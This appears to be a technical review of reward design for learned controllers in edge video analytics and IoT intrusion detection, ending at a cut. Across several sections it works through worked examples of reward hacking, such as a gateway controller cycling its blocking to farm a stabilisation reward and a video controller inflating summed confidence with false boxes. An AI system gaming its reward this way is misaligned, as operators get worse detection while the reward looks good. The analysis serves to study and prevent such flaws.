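# Weighted rewards for learned controllers that trade detection accuracy against latency and energy

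## What these controllers decide and how their reward is built

A detection system searches a stream of data for targets such as vehicles in a video feed or attacks in network traffic. Neural networks now do much of this searching, and the networks that find more usually need more time, electricity and memory. Many detection systems run on small computers close to the camera or sensor (edge computing), where all three are scarce. A second program, the controller, therefore decides from moment to moment how much of these resources to use for detection, or how to respond when something suspicious appears.

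Designers often train this controller by reinforcement learning. The controller tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and learns to favor actions that bring more reward. The reward is usually a weighted sum that adds a score for detection and subtracts penalties for delay, energy use and other drawbacks. This sum is the only information about the operator's goals available in training, so its terms and weights strongly affect what the controller learns.

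### Two kinds of controller

A video system has several settings that trade accuracy against speed, including the detection model, image resolution and frame rate. *Edge Video Analytics*, a survey of such systems (Xu, Razavi and Zheng, 2022), calls these settings knobs and each combination of them a configuration. A controller can choose a new configuration for every frame.

*EdgeVision* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind, built from four networked computers that analyse road-traffic video. For each frame, the controller picks the computer that will process it, one of four detection models, and one of five resolutions, giving 80 combinations. The strongest model at full resolution has an accuracy of 0.86 and takes 0.171 seconds on average, while the smallest model at the lowest resolution has an accuracy of 0.34 and takes 0.026 seconds. A slow choice also holds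 up every frame waiting behind it, so the total delay added by choosing higher accuracy depends on how busy the system is.

*Video Object Recognition in Mobile Edge Networks* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler choice. A small device either sends a frame to a server for full detection or tracks the already detected objects itself, using a method that needs little computation. On their hardware, tracking took about 0.47 seconds per frame, against 1.38 seconds for detection plus 0.07 seconds for the upload. Tracking gets worse as more time passes since the last full detection, and a new detection resets it.

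The other kind of controller sits at a network gateway, the machine that connects a group of household or industrial devices to the wider network. In *Green Deep Reinforcement Learning for IoT Edge Intrusion Detection*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2025) built two such controllers to defend against distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. One works without labelled examples of attacks. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal traffic. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar traffic poorly, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score. The controller only monitors traffic until the score passes a threshold, then chooses among four responses: limit the packet rate, restrict SYN requests (the packets that open a connection), drop the anomalous packets, or blacklist their source addresses.

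The two controllers act on different things, and this matters for the reward. The video controller changes how well the detector works but not what happens on the street, while the gateway controller changes the traffic itself, including legitimate users' traffic if it responds too harshly.

### States, actions and returns

The standard terms in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fit both cases. The *state* is the information the controller has when it decides. In Gao and colleagues' system, this is the recent request rate, queue lengths and the bandwidth between computers. In Jamshidi and colleagues' system, it is the packet rate, counts of two types of packet, the anomaly score and the autoencoder's compressed description of the traffic. The *action* is what the controller chooses to do, such as using a particular model and resolution or blocking traffic. The *policy* is the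 rule, possibly random, that maps states to actions. The *reward* is the number the controller receives after each action.

Training tries to maximise the *return*, which adds up rewards over time and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts. Guo and colleagues use 0.95, which weights a reward twenty frames later at a little over a third of its full value.

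A small calculation shows why the return matters more than the next reward. The reward here is accuracy minus half the processing delay in seconds, using delays that Guo and colleagues measured and one of the weights they tried. The delay lowers the reward by 0.725 per frame for detection and 0.235 for tracking. Guo and colleagues did not report this case. The accuracies below are invented, and the calculation assumes that no frame waits in a queue.

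| Choice | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Return (γ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect once, then track | 0.90 − 0.725 = 0.175 | 0.80 − 0.235 = 0.565 | 0.75 − 0.235 = 0.515 | 1.18 |
| Keep tracking from an old detection | 0.50 − 0.235 = 0.265 | 0.45 − 0.235 = 0.215 | 0.40 − 0.235 = 0.165 | 0.62 |

Tracking wins on the first frame. Detection wins over three, because the two frames after it benefit from the fresh start.

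Energy budgets produce the same effect. *PLAIground* (2026) compares ways of choosing among three wildfire detectors when a device has 450 joules to process 500 frames. Always choosing for quality gave 93.9% accuracy per frame, but the energy ran out after 180 frames, so accuracy over all 500 was only 33.8%. Always choosing the detector that used the least energy got through all 500 frames with 88.4% accuracy. A selector that varied its choice to stay within the budget also finished, with 91.3% accuracy.

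Guo and colleagues use a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each action in a given state. During training, the controller usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, so that it keeps trying alternatives. Training then adjusts the network to bring its old estimate closer to the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Jamshidi and colleagues use the same family of methods. Gao and colleagues adjust the probabilities of actions directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than a second network had predicted.

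### The weighted reward

Most of the rewards in this field are versions of one formula:

R = a·D − b·L − c·E − d·M − e·C

D represents how well the system detects targets or attacks. The other terms are penalties for latency (L, the delay before a result arrives), energy (E), memory use (M) and carbon emissions (C). The weights a to e are fixed positive numbers that the designer sets before training.

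The weights act as exchange rates. With a = 1 and b = 0.5 per second, one extra second of delay cancels a 0.5 gain in detection score. The controller should therefore accept that delay only if it raises the detection score by more than 0.5, after accounting for its effect on later rewards.

Few systems use every term. Gao and colleagues combine accuracy and delay, with a fixed penalty for dropped frames. Guo and colleagues split delay into the time spent processing a frame and the time it spends in the queue, each with its own weight. Jamshidi and colleagues include all four costs, and the form of their detection term depends on whether labels exist.

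Bista writes that a reward is "part of the model, not a fact of nature", but papers often treat the formula as a measurement of performance. Gao and colleagues define performance as a weighted sum of accuracy and delay, and report that their controller improves it by 33.6% to 86.4% over the alternatives they tested. Other weights would have given different percentages, even if every method's accuracy and delay had stayed the same.

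### What the detection term can measure

Detection has no single natural score. Suppose a gateway examines 1,000 connections, of which 100 belong to an attack. The counts are invented.

| | Gateway raises an alarm | Gateway raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 |
| Normal traffic | 45 | 855 |

Four common measures come from these four counts:

- The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm: 90 of 100, or 90%.
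- The *false-positive rate* is the share of normal connections that raise one: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct: 90 of 135, or 67%.
- *Accuracy* is the share of all connections that the gateway judges correctly: 945 of 1,000, or 94.5%.

Accuracy is a weak detection term when attacks are rare, because it mostly reflects how normal traffic is classified. A gateway that never raised an alarm would be 90% accurate on this traffic while missing every attack. Precision also falls as attacks become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 connections were hostile, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 15%.

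Published results also differ across the measures, though less sharply. Jamshidi and colleagues report 98.0% accuracy, 92.4% precision and 97.6% recall for their label-free system. At that precision, roughly one alarm in thirteen was false, which a reader could not tell from the accuracy alone.

In video, accuracy usually also depends on how well the system locates each object by drawing a box around it. A common measure is intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Guo and colleagues add up these values for a frame and divide by the number of objects actually present, so a missed object counts as zero. Another measure, mean average precision, combines precision and recall over a range of alarm thresholds and averages the result over object types.

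### The true objective and its proxies

None of these measures is the *true objective*, the outcome the operator wants. For a road camera, that is learning about dangerous situations in time to act. For a gateway, it is for attacks to fail and legitimate users to notice nothing. Training needs a number after every action, which the true objective rarely provides, so designers use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for all or part of the true objective.

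The substitution often happens in several steps. Xu and colleagues separate measures of the application, such as how close a vehicle count comes to the real count, from measures of a general task, such as mean average precision. Most of the systems they surveyed use general-task measures, partly because these carry over from one application to another and partly because they "more or less" reflect how the application performs. That is probably true on average, but a controller picks configurations frame by frame, and it is hard to tell from an average which frames it will process less accurately.

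Gao and colleagues had no human labels for measuring accuracy, so they followed earlier work and treated the output of their most accurate model at full resolution as the correct answer. Their detection term therefore measures agreement with that model, not with what is actually on the street. If the large model misses a cyclist, the detection term does not penalize a smaller model for missing the same cyclist.

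Even with perfect labels, an accuracy measure would not fully capture how much an error matters to people on the road. *RAMS* (2026), which describes a model-switching system for small on-board computers, points out that a low-resolution pass takes the same accuracy penalty on an empty road as on one with a pedestrian close by. *RAMS* therefore uses a score that gives different weight to frames in which the detector has found a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. This score is closer to the true objective but still a proxy, because a pedestrian the detector misses cannot change the frame's weight when the detector itself supplies that information.

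Delay is easier to measure than accuracy. In *Graph Neural Assisted Actor-Critic for Latency-Efficient Edge Vision System* (2026), a server sends two figures back to the controller after each transmission, a measured delay and a "proxy" for accuracy. Most weighted rewards similarly use a direct measurement of latency, while their detection term depends on labels, another model or indirect signs. This difference creates an opening for reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true objective suffers.

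Labels may also be available at one stage but not another. Guo and colleagues need labelled boxes to compute the reward during training. Afterwards the controller runs with a fixed policy, and no reward is computed that could reflect a drop in accuracy on an unfamiliar street.

### Why designers learn the policy and add up the terms

A designer could write rules by hand instead of training a controller. Guo and colleagues compare their controller with two such rules, one that runs full detection every 15 frames and one that runs it when the image has shifted by more than a set amount. Rules like these work best when conditions stay the same, which is rare in these systems. In Gao and colleagues' system, requests reach the computers at rates that change over time and follow no assumed pattern, and each computer's best choice depends on what the others are doing. *FCPO* (2025), on video analytics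 at the edge, adds that schedulers which rebalance work between devices and servers run only periodically, while conditions on each device change between runs.

Designers can write a formula for queueing delay, but not for the accuracy a model will reach on the next frame at a given resolution, because accuracy depends on what the frame contains. They can instead measure average accuracy in advance, as Gao and colleagues did, or let the controller learn from the results of its own choices.

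The reason for adding the terms together is more mundane: standard algorithms need a single number. A deep Q-network chooses the action with the highest estimate. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, one model at 720P scores 0.81 in 0.138 seconds and another scores 0.62 in 0.065 seconds. Neither is "highest" until someone decides what a second is worth. A weighted sum settles this at little technical cost, because discounting and adding work on each term separately. For accuracy and latency alone,

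return of (a·D − b·L) = a × (return of D) − b × (return of L).

*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) notes that a problem with linearly weighted objectives can always be rewritten as a single-reward problem, so existing algorithms apply unchanged. However, a linear weighting also limits which solutions training can find, a limitation that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) treats as well established.

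According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), an engineer usually assigns rewards and penalties, trains the controller, looks at what it does, and changes the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process". Doubling the weight on one term need not double the result it stands for, and the engineer sees only the policies that the chosen weights produced. Setting b and c also determines how many missed detections a second of latency or a joule of energy is worth, and Hayes and colleagues think an engineer should not make that choice alone when the stakes are high.

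## The detection term when no labels arrive

A deployed detection controller rarely receives labels showing whether its decisions were correct. When a gateway drops a packet, the packet never reaches its destination, so nobody sees whether it would have done harm. When the gateway misses an attack, the hostile traffic passes through with everything else that looked normal. A street camera receives no list of the people and cars it records. Datasets have labels because someone added them, and laboratory tests have them because the experimenters launched the attacks themselves.

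A lack of labels after deployment causes little trouble for a controller like Guo and colleagues', which learns from labelled data and then runs with a fixed policy. A controller that keeps learning needs a detection term based on something the system can observe, such as a confidence score or a change in the traffic.

### Two versions of a gateway's reward

Jamshidi and colleagues changed their detection term between versions of their paper, which makes the substitution easy to see. One of their two gateway controllers, AutoDRL-IDS, learns from labelled traffic. The other, DeepEdgeIDS, is the label-free system with the autoencoder. The first version of the paper gave both the same reward:

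R = α₁·DR − α₂·FPR − penalties for latency, energy, memory and carbon

DR is the detection rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. Calculating either requires knowing which connections were hostile, so a gateway without labels could not compute this reward from live traffic.

The revision of July 2026 keeps the label-based measures for AutoDRL-IDS and gives DeepEdgeIDS a detection term with three parts:

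D = w₁·A + w₂·S − w₃·B

A is *anomaly confidence*, which rises as the current traffic departs from what the autoencoder learned to reconstruct. S is *stabilisation*, the fall in packet rate after the controller responds. B is a cost for blocking traffic. If P is the packet rate, the stabilisation part works like this:

S = (P before − P after) / P before, or 0 if the rate rises.

A fall from 1,000 packets to 200 therefore scores 0.8.

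Jamshidi and colleagues give the weights only as symbols, so a reader cannot work out how much blocking the controller should accept for a given fall in traffic. Their sensitivity test varies an exploration coefficient, ε, which affects how much the controller experiments during training, rather than the weights. They tried values from 0.5 to 2.0 for DeepEdgeIDS and found the best convergence near 1.0. One statement of the reward also uses ε for the memory weight, so readers could easily mistake this for a test of the weights.

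### What the detection results measure

For training and offline evaluation, Jamshidi and colleagues used Bot-IoT, a dataset of simulated traffic from connected devices, and cut its 80 features to eight. They then built a physical testbed with small ESP32 devices, Raspberry Pi 4 gateways, a router, a monitoring workstation and a computer that launched the attacks. To imitate previously unseen attacks, they varied the packet sizes, timing and protocols of the flood attacks.

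| | DeepEdgeIDS, offline | DeepEdgeIDS, live | AutoDRL-IDS, offline | AutoDRL-IDS, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Precision | 92.4% | 93.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| Recall | 97.6% | 98.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| F1 | 94.9% | 93.0% | 91.3% | 90.0% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score. The live precision and recall of DeepEdgeIDS should give an F1 of about 95.7%, but the reported F1 is 93.0%, so at least one of the three figures is probably wrong or comes from a different calculation. The label-free system still did well on these attacks and beat the supervised one on every measure. However, four of the six existing detectors in the paper's comparison had higher accuracy, up to 99.34%.

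These results are weaker evidence about the reward than they appear. In DeepEdgeIDS, the autoencoder and a threshold decide when traffic is suspicious, and the controller then chooses a response. Accuracy and recall mostly measure detection, while the reward trains the choice of response. A test of the reward would have to measure how much hostile and how much legitimate traffic each response stopped.

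The paper includes a log of the testbed under attack. It shows normal operation, then rate limiting once the estimated attack probability reached 90.5%, then blacklisting as the attack became severe. This escalation is sensible, but the log entries are about ten minutes apart, too sparse to show what the controller did from one step to the next.

### Anomaly confidence

The first part of the label-free term, A, does not affect how the controller's four responses compare. The traffic that determines A has already arrived by the time the controller compares them, so if A is 0.9, every response gets the same 0.9.

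The current action can still affect A at later steps, which gives the controller an incentive to let an attack continue. Suppose A is 0.9 while a flood continues and 0.1 once it has ended, with a discount of 0.9 and a weight of 1. These values are invented, and Jamshidi and colleagues did not report this behaviour.

- If the flood never ends, the return from A is 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.0.
- If the first response ends it, the return is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.8.

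The controller loses 7.2 by stopping the attack. Stabilisation adds at most 1 for a single fall, so w₂ would have to be more than seven times w₁ for these two terms together to reward ending the flood.

Whether this happens in practice depends on where the gateway takes its measurements. If it computes the anomaly score from traffic that has not yet passed through the filter, dropping packets does not change the score, and A is close to a harmless constant. But packet rates measured there would not fall either, so S would not reflect much of what the controller does. If both measurements are taken after the filter, S works, but a successful response also removes the reward from A.

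A designer could fix this by making A depend on the action, for instance by adding reward when the controller restricts traffic with a high anomaly score and subtracting reward when it restricts traffic with a low one. A would then give the controller feedback on each action. But the controller would still be learning to follow the autoencoder's scores, and a flood that resembles normal traffic would get a low score however much damage it did.

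Jamshidi and colleagues say that DeepEdgeIDS minimises the combined probability of missed attacks and false alarms. Its label-free reward includes neither probability, so that result would have to come from the autoencoder, or from A and S happening to correlate with both kinds of error.

### Stabilisation and the blocking cost

Stabilisation is the more useful signal because it depends on the controller's actions. During a flood, a sharp fall in packet rate after a response is decent evidence that the response worked.

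S does not depend on whose packets disappeared. If fifty cameras reconnect after a power cut and all upload their recordings, a controller that throttles them from 1,000 packets to 200 earns the same 0.8 as one that cuts attack traffic by the same amount. Traffic also falls when an attacker pauses or when people go to bed, and whatever response was active at the time is rewarded. Over a long training run, those falls should mostly add noise, whereas the reward for throttling legitimate users introduces a consistent bias.

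S also ignores rises, so the controller can earn the same reward repeatedly by letting the traffic return. Suppose that a flood of UDP packets, which need no connection, sends 1,000 packets per step. The controller drops most of them, leaving 200. On the next step it restricts SYN requests instead, which does nothing to UDP traffic, and the rate goes back to 1,000. Then it drops them again. With a discount of 0.9, the return from S is

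0.8 + 0 + 0.81 × 0.8 + 0 + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.2.

A controller that cuts the rate to 200 and holds it there earns 0.8 once and nothing afterwards. The alternating policy lets through three times as much traffic on average and scores about five times as high. These scores are calculated from the formula, and Jamshidi and colleagues did not observe this behavior. A controller might never discover the alternating pattern in training, but one that did would have no reason under the formula to avoid it.

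A blocking penalty does little to prevent the cycle, though it could stop the controller from restricting traffic for a trivial gain and, if it is large enough, from throttling the fifty cameras. Suppose the controller receives a penalty c for every step on which it blocks packets. Holding the rate at 200, as the operator wants, requires blocking on every step and adds up to a penalty of 10c over time, while alternating adds up to only about 5.3c.

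Charging c only when a new block begins does not help either. The lasting cut is then worth 0.8 − c and the cycle is worth about 5.3 times that, so the cycle is still better whenever c is below 0.8. Above 0.8, both are worse than not blocking at all.

A penalty that rises with how normal the blocked traffic looks would protect legitimate users better, because the penalty would be larger for throttling the cameras than for blocking a flood. But because the penalty for blocking a flood would be small, the controller would still be free to alternate during an attack.

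### Shaping rewards that cancel

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem long before learned controllers ran on gateways. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle rider received a reward for progress towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The rider learned to go in circles, collecting the reward on each lap.

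A reward of this kind, which a designer adds to guide learning, is called a *shaping reward*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe to add. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), called the *potential*, to every state s. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

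The first part holds because every potential except the starting one cancels. Each is added to the return on arrival in a state and subtracted, with the same discount, on departure. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change.

On the gateway, a natural potential is Φ = −P/1000, so that quieter traffic has a higher potential. A fall from 1,000 to 200 now gives a reward of 0.82, and the rise back to 1,000 gives −0.70. The table compares the returns from this design, the original stabilisation term and a third design that gives a reward of 1 − P/1000 on every step, for different packet rates after the response. All returns use a discount of 0.9 and a starting value of 1,000 packets.

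| Packet rate | Reward for falls only | Potential-based reward | Reward for a low rate at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Drops to 200 and stays there | 0.8 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Alternates between 200 and 1,000 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

Potential-based shaping removes the advantage of cycling, but it also removes the advantage of stopping the flood, so all three policies get the same return. This follows from the theorem, since a shaping reward is only meant to help the controller find policies that are good by some other reward. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a controller with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as one that has the potential built into its initial estimates of the return.

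DeepEdgeIDS therefore cannot get its goal from a potential-based version of S and needs another term to reward ending an attack. Rewarding a low packet rate at each step does this in the example and puts the three policies in the right order, but it would also encourage the controller to throttle the cameras for as long as possible. That bias comes from using packet rate as the proxy, and changing how the reward treats rises and falls will not remove it.

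### Box confidence in place of accuracy

Video systems usually have a more direct substitute for labels. An object detector gives each box it draws a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system can read these scores without labels for the frame.

Tan and Cao (2021), in *Deep Learning on Mobile Devices Through Neural Processing Units and Edge Computing*, use confidence to decide whether a phone should accept the answer from a compressed network running on its own chip or send the frame to a server. The phone will still accept a wrong answer if the confidence is high, but the system gains nothing by raising its confidence scores.

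In *Task-Oriented Computation Offloading for Edge Inference*, Li, Bi and Zhang (2026) replace accuracy with detector confidence in their controller's objective because no labels arrive during operation. Three moving devices send images to one server and share its bandwidth. For each image, the controller chooses among four resolutions, each with half the width and height of the one before. The ideal objective is accuracy minus a weight times the delay, where accuracy is the share of real objects that the detector boxes with an overlap of at least 0.5. The substitute for accuracy is the sum of the confidence scores of all boxes in the image.

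They call this sum "strongly correlated with actual detection performance", citing *AutoML for video analytics with edge computing* (Galanopoulos, Ayala-Romero and colleagues, 2021). Their own simulations offer some support, although they give no correlation coefficient. They used a labelled driving dataset, so they could calculate both average confidence and average accuracy afterwards, and the two followed similar trends as the wireless signal weakened or more devices joined.

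Similar long-run averages are encouraging, but they do not show whether the sum ranks the four resolutions of the same image correctly, and the controller depends on that ranking. A high correlation across images would not show this either, because a busy street tends to produce more boxes than an empty one at any resolution, so the sum mostly reflects how much there is to see.

The comparison with an ideal controller has a similar limit. Li and colleagues report that their controller's accuracy was on average 1.22% below that of an exhaustive search over all combinations of resolutions. But the search maximised the same proxy as the controller, summed confidence minus delay. The result therefore shows that the controller optimises the proxy well, but is weaker evidence of how much accuracy a controller with access to labels could have reached.

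Li and colleagues also used confidence to choose their delay weight. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 cut the total delay across the three devices from 1.83 to 0.58 seconds, while total confidence fell by 6.9%, from 5.21 to 4.85. That drop could mean slightly lower scores on the same objects, which would hardly matter, or that the detector no longer found some distant pedestrians.

Summing the scores also changes how long a controller will wait to detect an object. In an image with ten objects, missing one lowers accuracy by 0.1 but can lower summed confidence by almost 1. At a weight of 1 per second, a controller that maximised accuracy would wait at most a tenth of a second to recover the object, while one that maximised summed confidence might wait nearly a full second. An operator may want this on a crowded street, but the same weight now trades accuracy against delay differently depending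 on how many objects are in the scene. Li and colleagues used a weight of 4 for a second dataset of drone footage, which they describe as dense with objects.

The more serious weakness is that false boxes raise the sum. Suppose an image contains four pedestrians. At full resolution, the detector finds all four with a confidence of 0.8 each, for a total of 3.2. At a lower resolution, it finds three of them, also at 0.8 each, and draws two boxes around shadows at 0.5 each, which brings the total to 3.4. Accuracy has fallen from 1 to 0.75, yet the lower resolution scores higher even before the time saved is counted. Duplicate boxes around one pedestrian would also inflate the total if the detector failed to merge them.

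A controller's available actions determine how far it can exploit this. Li and colleagues' controller has limited opportunities because it uses a single detector and can change only the resolution. A controller that also chose between detection models, as Gao and colleagues' does, could learn to prefer whichever model gave the highest scores, even if those scores were unjustified. A controller that could lower the threshold for reporting a box could exploit the sum most easily. A hundred worthless boxes scored at 0.05 each would add 5.0, more than the total that Li and colleagues measured across three devices at their chosen weight.

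Averaging the scores instead of adding them would stop weak extra boxes from raising the reward, but the controller could then earn more by missing lower-scoring objects. For example, a clearly visible car detected at 0.95 would earn a higher reward alone than with nine pedestrians detected at 0.7.

### When attacks are rare

Having labels does not guarantee a good detection term either. AutoDRL-IDS has labels, but its reward formula uses the detection rate and false-positive rate, while its published pseudocode lists "accuracy" as a reward input. When attacks are rare, the choice between these measures can determine whether detection adds enough reward to be worth running.

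Suppose that 1% of connections are hostile. The detector has the 97.6% recall that Jamshidi and colleagues report for DeepEdgeIDS, and an assumed false-positive rate of 0.5%. Its accuracy is

0.01 × 0.976 + 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.9948.

A gateway that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 0.99, and running the detector raises that by only 0.0048. If the reward is accuracy minus an energy penalty, the best policy is to leave the detector off when running it adds more than about 0.005 to the penalty for each decision.

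DeepEdgeIDS could not do this, because its controller chooses only among responses and the autoencoder always runs. The calculation applies to controllers that can skip detection or switch to a detector that uses fewer resources, where a penalty of 0.005 is easy to reach by accident because it looks negligible beside an accuracy close to 1.

The margin disappears, even with no penalty for energy, if the detector raises slightly more false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its accuracy is 0.9899, just below that of the gateway that never raises an alarm. If the offline accuracy, precision and recall for DeepEdgeIDS all describe the same test traffic, they imply that its false-positive rate was about 1.9% and that about 19% of the traffic was hostile. On a network where only 1% of traffic is hostile, the same detector's accuracy would fall to about 0.981, and roughly two in three alarms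 would be false.

The detection rate and false-positive rate avoid this problem because each is calculated within a single class. With equal weights, the detector in the first example scores 0.976 − 0.005 = 0.971 and the silent gateway scores 0, so an energy penalty of 0.005 no longer changes which one scores higher.

To get the same effect from a reward after each decision, the designer has to count a caught attack as 1/0.01 = 100 and a false alarm as about −1. The reward is then near zero for long stretches and occasionally large. This weighting also requires an estimate of how common attacks are, which a gateway without labels cannot get directly. An analyst could check a random sample of connections by hand, but a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten attacks, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by about ten percentage points.

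## How latency, energy, memory and emissions enter the reward

Latency, energy, memory and emissions seem easier to measure than detection accuracy because they don't require labels. For example, a clock can time a frame and a meter can measure a gateway's power draw. But each measurement covers only certain devices, certain requests and a certain period of time. A controller can lower the measured value by shifting delay, energy use, memory use or emissions to devices, requests or times that aren't measured, and it receives the same reward as if it had eliminated them.

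### Latency

Jamshidi and colleagues' published testbed log contains two measures of delay. Response time was 0.35 seconds in normal operation and 0.65 seconds under severe attack, while latency was 5.2 and 9.2 milliseconds. They state their reward once with a penalty on response time and once with a latency term, L. In seconds and before weighting, the penalty under severe attack would be 0.65 with response time and 0.009 with latency. The choice also affects how their two systems compare, because the label-free DeepEdgeIDS had clearly lower latency than the supervised AutoDRL-IDS, but the difference in response time was not statistically significant.

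A weighted sum adds up delays, so over a long run it mostly reflects the mean. Suppose one controller finishes every frame in 100 milliseconds, while another finishes 95 frames out of 100 in 50 milliseconds and takes 900 milliseconds for each of the other five. The second earns more reward because its mean is lower, at 92.5 milliseconds, despite the five slow frames. Operators often care more about the longest delays, and set limits on measures such as the 99th percentile, the delay that 99% of requests stay within. Bista gives a hypothetical network controller whose reward rises from 14.2 to 18.7 while its 95th-percentile latency rises from 19.5 to 31.8 milliseconds.

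Exact calculations show the same problem. Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru (2026), in *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum*, modelled a system small enough to compute its best possible policy. Devices send tasks to either of two nearby edge servers or a distant cloud. Half the tasks are critical, with a latency limit of 50 milliseconds, and half are analytics tasks, with a limit of 90 milliseconds. The mean latencies below are this report's averages of the figures for the two task types.

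| Policy | Mean latency | Critical tasks late | Analytics tasks late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fastest edge server if it meets the limit, otherwise cloud | 42.6 ms | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Trained controller, same penalty for every late task | 42.9 ms | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Rule that keeps edge capacity free for critical tasks | 41.9 ms | 1.3% | 24.1% |
| Best policy when a late critical task costs five times as much | 41.8 ms | 2.1% | 15.8% |

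The means differ by about one millisecond, while the share of critical tasks that finish late varies ninefold. Under the first rule, critical tasks took 45.4 milliseconds on average, well within their limit, but more than one in nine missed it.

A percentile is hard to put directly into a reward because it describes many frames, while the controller receives its reward after each action. A penalty for each late frame is easier to include and gets closer to what the operator wants. The second row shows that this penalty is not enough when some frames matter more than others.

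The way a test generates requests can also hide high tail latency. Some load generators send each request only after the previous one has finished. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), which concerns language-model servers, warns that an overloaded system then receives less work, so its tail latency looks healthy. A street camera, however, keeps producing frames even when the detector falls behind. If a controller is trained in a simulator that waits for each frame to finish, the queue that its slow choices would cause on a real camera never forms during training.

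### Work that is refused or never finished

A dropped frame has no finishing time, so it is usually missing from the latency figures. If nine frames take 0.1 seconds each and one takes 2 seconds, the mean is 0.29 seconds. Dropping the slow frame lowers the mean to 0.1 seconds.

A penalty for missed deadlines can have a similar effect. Once a frame is certain to be late, finishing it earns no reward and delays the frames behind it. *Revisiting Service Level Objectives and System Level Metrics* (2024) describes this in language-model servers that maximise goodput, the amount of work finished on time. These servers often abandon requests that can no longer meet their time limit, which is worse for users than a late answer, according to the paper. Abandoning a stale frame may be sensible for a road camera, since a newer one is already waiting, but a gateway that abandons a slow inspection has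 to block the traffic or let it through unchecked.

One remedy is Gao and colleagues' fixed penalty for dropped frames. *FAuNO* (2025), a system for sharing work among edge computers, adds a fixed amount to the controller's reward for each completed task and subtracts the same amount for each dropped one. Tasks that sit in a queue indefinitely count as neither, so *FAuNO* also penalises the controller for full queues.

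On a gateway, refusing work can lower every cost term at once. Blocked packets need no further processing and produce no latency reading, even if a legitimate user is waiting for a reply. In Jamshidi and colleagues' log, the readings all fell after the gateway blacklisted an address:

| | Severe attack | About ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | 9.2 ms | 6.1 ms |
| Processor use | 39.6% | 22.8% |
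| Memory use | 65.3% | 35.4% |
| Energy | 138.4 J | 72.5 J |

Some of this fall may have come from the attack easing. To the extent that blocking caused the fall, blocking the fifty reconnecting cameras would bring the same savings, in addition to the reward it already earns from the stabilisation term.

### Energy and where the meter stops

Jamshidi and colleagues calculate energy as power multiplied by the length of a step. They call it overhead, but it includes the energy the gateway would use while idle. This matters little if every step lasts the same time, because the idle energy then adds the same penalty to every action and doesn't change which one is best.

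An energy reading also depends on the length of the step it covers. The log records 0.962 joules in normal operation and 138.4 under severe attack, 144 times as much, while processor use only tripled. If each reading covered one response time, the gateway would have drawn about 2.7 watts in normal operation and 213 under attack. The standard power supply for the Raspberry Pi 4 gateways delivers about 15 watts. If the readings are for one gateway, the attack reading must therefore cover at least nine seconds, and much of the apparent rise could come from timing a longer interval. A controller that received these numbers as rewards would learn that handling attacks takes far more energy than normal operation, even if the difference came mostly from the longer interval.

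In *A Reinforcement-Learning-Based Energy-Efficient Framework for Multi-Task Video Analytics Pipeline*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2021) count the energy used by four parts of a camera device: the image sensor, the image processor, the main processor and the link between them. They calculate it from a model of a Raspberry Pi 3 with a Sony sensor, in which most of the energy depends on the resolution. Their controller chooses only the resolution, so it cannot send work to another machine. The total also includes the energy used by the controller itself, which is about 4.2%.

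A controller can lower a device's measured energy use by sending frames to a server, but this may increase total energy use. As a made-up example, detecting objects in a frame might take 5 joules on the device, or 1 joule to upload the frame plus 12 on the server. Offloading would then save 4 joules on the device but use 8 more overall. A server could also be more efficient than the device. Measuring only the device's energy is appropriate if the operator wants to make a battery last, but if the goal is a lower electricity bill or lower emissions, the reward also needs an estimate of the server's energy.

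Some designs instead add a penalty or a price for using the cloud. Golla and colleagues subtract 0.1 from the reward for every task sent there. The controllers trained with their two better learning methods kept at least 91% of tasks at the edge. *A Privacy-Aware and Sustainable Joint Optimization for Resource-Constrained Internet of Things* includes energy, carbon and the price of cloud computing in one problem, and reports a cloud bill about 74% lower than the best alternative's in simulation. Both approaches give the controller a reason to limit its use of the cloud, but neither the penalty nor the price measures the cloud's energy use.

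### Memory

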